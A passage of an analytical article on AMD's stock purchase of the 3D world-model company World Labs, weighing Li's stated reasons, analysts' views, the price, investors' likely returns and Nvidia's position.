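It is less clear that AMD had to own World Labs to learn what AI models will need from its chips. The two companies had been tuning World Labs' models for AMD's chips since 2025, and AMD's other customers can also tell it what they need. Owning the lab has some advantage, since employees can probably speak more freely about unreleased models than customers can. But most AI chips run language models, and a team that specialises in 3D may not be the best guide to what those will need.

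### Li's reasons for selling

Li published an essay on the day of the announcement called *To Seek a Newer World*, a phrase from Tennyson's poem *Ulysses*, and explained the sale in a post on X. In the post, which Oreskovic quotes, she argued that without a focused hardware effort, AI "is hobbled in efficiency" and scale, and that for World Labs' purposes it "remains trapped in the digital world". In AMD's announcement, she said her team would get the resources and engineering depth to speed up its research.

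World Labs gave a third reason, which was to build an "open AI ecosystem" with AMD, running from hardware to "widely accessible open models".

The argument about hardware fits the company's products. Frameboy needs a powerful cloud server for as long as someone is exploring a scene, so a chip that runs it at half the cost would significantly affect whether World Labs could sell it. World Labs also expected Atlas to keep improving as the company used more computing power to train it.

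In the post, Li repeated her founding belief that language alone isn't enough to develop AI. She was more accommodating in November, when she appeared with Su at the Conference on Robot Learning. She said there that leading language and vision-language models have different strengths from specialised models, according to 凤凰网's *547亿元收购后首次同台！李飞飞对话苏姿丰，详解统一世界模型Atlas* (2026). By then general-purpose models had become quite good at controlling robots.

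### How analysts and investors reacted

The analysts cited in *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack* (Singal, 2026) viewed the purchase favourably. Shrish Pant of Gartner argued that AMD can't win by selling cheaper chips, because Nvidia won business customers with an entire ecosystem. Pant thought the purchase makes AMD a "full-stack player" that can supply everything from chips to ready-to-use models for robotics. Parv Sharma of Counterpoint Research thought the deal could help AMD narrow the gap with Nvidia in software.

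"Full-stack" is a generous description of what AMD got, which was models that generate and reconstruct 3D scenes, and SceniX's methods for copying robot tasks into simulation. World Labs had not released a physics engine or a general-purpose robot policy, and some of its robotics examples ran in Nvidia's Isaac Sim. Nvidia also had Cosmos, which can output a robot's actions. The subheading of Singal's article, that the deal narrows Nvidia's lead "a little", seems about right.

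At the robotics conference, Su called physical AI, and robots in particular, an opportunity worth hundreds of billions of dollars over the next few years. She said AMD had a decent-sized robotics research team but that its efforts were still at an early stage.

Other coverage focused on the two executives. In *With AMD's $8.2 billion World Labs deal*, Hinchliffe (2026) presented the purchase as bringing together two women at the top of a male-dominated industry.

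AMD's shareholders hardly reacted. The shares were roughly flat in after-hours trading on 28 September. They fell 5.6% on the day AMD completed the deal, but investors had known the price for seven weeks by then. *AMD Falls 5.6% on World Labs Purchase Day* (Coleman, 2026) attributes the drop to a broad fall in chip stocks. AMD was worth around $1 trillion when it announced the deal and was paying with less than 1% of the company, so even shareholders who thought the purchase a complete waste had little reason to sell.

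### An expensive way to hire researchers?

A sceptic could call the acquisition a very expensive way to hire researchers. AMD's announcement supports that view, since it is mostly about gaining "a world-class team of researchers and model experts" and barely mentions World Labs' products.

AMD paid a very high price per employee. Li put the team at about 30 people in November 2025. It had certainly grown since, if only because of SceniX, but even with 200 employees, AMD would have paid $41 million for each.

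Besides the team, AMD now owns Atlas, Marble and the methods behind them, which a rival couldn't have obtained by hiring a few of the researchers. But Tencent had already given away a system similar to Marble, and Atlas's lead over specialised reconstruction models was small. Technology in this field gets out of date quickly, and it is the team that can produce the next version.

Whether the price was too high therefore depends mainly on chip sales. If AMD keeps half of every extra dollar of sales after paying to make the chips, it would need $16.4 billion of extra sales to earn back $8.2 billion, before counting the laboratory's salaries and computing. AMD's revenue in the third quarter was $13.4 billion, or about $53.5 billion a year at that rate. Over five years, the extra sales would have to average about 6% of that annual revenue.

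That isn't absurd for a company whose quarterly revenue had just grown by 45%. But nobody will be able to say how many of those sales AMD owes to World Labs. If a cloud provider buys AMD chips in 2029, the reason could be a design that Li's team influenced, the price, or a shortage of Nvidia chips.

### Had World Labs run out of money for computing?

Another suspicion is that World Labs sold because it could no longer afford to train its models. Some evidence supports this. Li named resources as a reason for the sale, and World Labs wrote that its plans required "scaling our efforts, scaling our reach, and getting closer to the hardware".

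World Labs had probably not spent the whole $1 billion, though. At $3 an hour per data-centre chip, spending it all on computing between 18 February and 28 September would have required more than 60,000 chips running day and night. Even after paying salaries and buying SceniX, the company would have needed tens of thousands of chips to use up the rest, far more than its disclosures suggest it had.

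Investors were still interested in world models, since AMI Labs and General Intuition both raised large sums after the World Labs round. World Labs had a new model to show by September and could probably have raised more money, but it would have been competing with Google and Nvidia, which fund their models from their other businesses.

The sale looks more like a decision about the next few years than a rescue. World Labs could have paid for its next model, and perhaps several after that, but it could not have counted on paying for ever larger ones without much higher sales or a new funding round every year or so. The company published no accounts, however, so a cash shortage can't be ruled out.

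### A price that sales can't explain

The suspicion about revenue is the easiest to accept. If AMD had paid 20 times annual sales, a high price for most software companies, World Labs would have needed sales of $410 million a year. That would take about 1.7 million people paying for Marble's $20 monthly plan all year, or 325 million worlds generated through the API.

Nothing in the companies' announcements suggests sales on that scale, and AMD would have had good reason to mention them. A few contracts with robotics companies or film studios could have brought in more than the subscriptions did, but they would have had to be very large.

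World Labs' low revenue matters less to AMD than it would to most buyers, because AMD can make its money from chips. A buyer with no chips to sell might have offered much less, so the sale price, like the February valuation, is limited evidence of what World Labs is worth.

### What Autodesk may have made

Autodesk's return is the easiest to estimate because it disclosed its $200 million investment. If the reported $5 billion valuation included the new money, Autodesk's stake was 4%, worth $328 million at the sale price. If it didn't, the stake was 3.3%, worth about $273 million.

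Both figures assume that every share received the same amount and that World Labs issued no more shares after February. Both assumptions are often wrong for start-ups. They give new shares to employees and use them to buy other companies, which reduces other shareholders' percentages. World Labs may have paid for SceniX with new shares.

A buyer can also reserve part of the price for employees who stay, often in shares they receive over several years. AMD hasn't said whether it did this, but it probably did, since Li's team could otherwise have left soon after the sale.

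Investors usually hold preferred shares, which protect them if the company sells for a low price. Most commonly, these let an investor choose between getting the original investment back and taking a normal share of the sale price. Autodesk would have taken the normal share, because $328 million is more than the $200 million it invested. With a rarer type, called participating preferred, investors get their money back first and then also share in the rest. World Labs had announced $1.23 billion of funding in total, so $6.97 billion would have remained, and Autodesk would have received $200 million plus 4% of the remainder.

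The table shows how much these terms could matter. The last three rows start from the first.

| Assumption | Autodesk's AMD shares | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The $5 billion included the new money | $328 million | 64% |
| The $5 billion did not include it | $273 million | 37% |
| New shares issued after February made up 5% of the company | $312 million | 56% |
| AMD reserved a fifth of the price for staff who stay | $262 million | 31% |
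| All investors held participating preferred shares | $479 million | 139% |

Autodesk almost certainly made money on paper, unless the final valuation was well above $5 billion. At a valuation of $8.2 billion including the new money, it would have made nothing. The gain also depends on when Autodesk sells its AMD shares. If the agreement fixed the number of shares, the two-day fall in AMD's price at the end of October alone would have cut a holding worth $328 million to $270 million.

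Autodesk has not published a figure for the sale but may include one in its next results. AMD's annual report should also show how much AMD paid and how much of that was for staff.

### The earlier investors

Investors from 2024 did far better. The Financial Times' figures imply that investors in that year's second round paid about $100 million for at most about 10% of the company. If they bought nothing in February and the new shares made up 20% of World Labs, their stake fell to at most about 8%, worth up to about $656 million at the sale, or six and a half times what they paid. Earlier investors presumably made more.

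AMD had also invested in World Labs in 2024, which is probably why Li called Su an early investor in her post. AMD didn't have to pay for the shares it already held. If it owned 3% of the company, for example, it could have issued stock worth about $246 million less than the headline price.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia had invested in World Labs in both 2024 and 2026, so it owned part of a company that AMD, its closest rival, was buying. World Labs also lists Intel, which competes with AMD in processors, among its backers.

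Because AMD paid entirely in stock, Nvidia presumably received AMD shares, unless it had already sold its stake. The size of that stake isn't public, but 3% would have been worth the same $246 million. That is trivial for Nvidia, and it could sell the shares once any restrictions expired.

Nvidia probably couldn't have blocked the sale. Investment agreements in start-ups usually include a "drag-along" clause, which forces small shareholders to accept a sale that a specified majority has approved. World Labs' agreements are private, so it isn't certain that they include one. Nvidia also had little to gain from opposing the sale, because it has its own world models and its robotics software works with scenes from other sources.

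Nvidia lost its say, however small, in World Labs' direction, and an independent partner whose scenes made Isaac Sim more useful. AMD now decides how much effort World Labs puts into supporting Isaac Sim. Nvidia made a profit on its World Labs shares, but owning them didn't keep World Labs as a buyer of its chips.

### Marble, Atlas and the promise of open models

When it announced the sale, World Labs made a general promise about research and open models but didn't say what would happen to Marble. It opened Atlas to the public four days before AMD completed the purchase, which suggests it meant to keep selling products for now. At the robotics conference, Li said the team was testing how useful Atlas is for robot simulation.

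AMD has emphasised research more than products. EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026) presents World Labs as a source of expertise for AMD's hardware business. Film-makers who rely on Marble might reasonably worry about its future, since a few million dollars in subscriptions would add little to AMD's revenue. But AMD may keep Marble running because its users show what world models are good for, and because Marble no longer has to make a profit.

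The promise of open models is similarly vague. World Labs didn't say which models it would open, when, or under what licence, and "widely accessible" could mean weights that anyone can download or just a cheap API. The company has released Spark as open-source software, but it hadn't published the weights of Marble, RTFM or Atlas by the time of the sale.

AMD has a good reason to keep the promise. As an independent company, World Labs had to charge for its models, but AMD can give them away and profit when people buy chips to run them, as Nvidia does with Cosmos. At the conference, Li and Su also called for public-sector researchers to get more computing power so that they can evaluate AI systems and inform the public. Downloadable versions of Atlas would help them do this, especially if AMD dropped World Labs' ban on benchmarking.

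The companies have not said whether World Labs' models will continue to run on Nvidia's chips. This makes no difference to most customers, because they use Marble and Atlas through a website or an API, and the splats they download work on any suitable graphics card. Someone who builds robot simulations in Isaac Sim can keep importing Marble's files.

If AMD ever released Atlas's weights, it could tune the model for ROCm and leave others to adapt it for CUDA. That would matter to a robotics company that wanted to run Atlas on its own Nvidia servers. Li said in January that her team had a model working on AMD's chip in under a week, so outside developers could probably adapt Atlas for Nvidia's chips.
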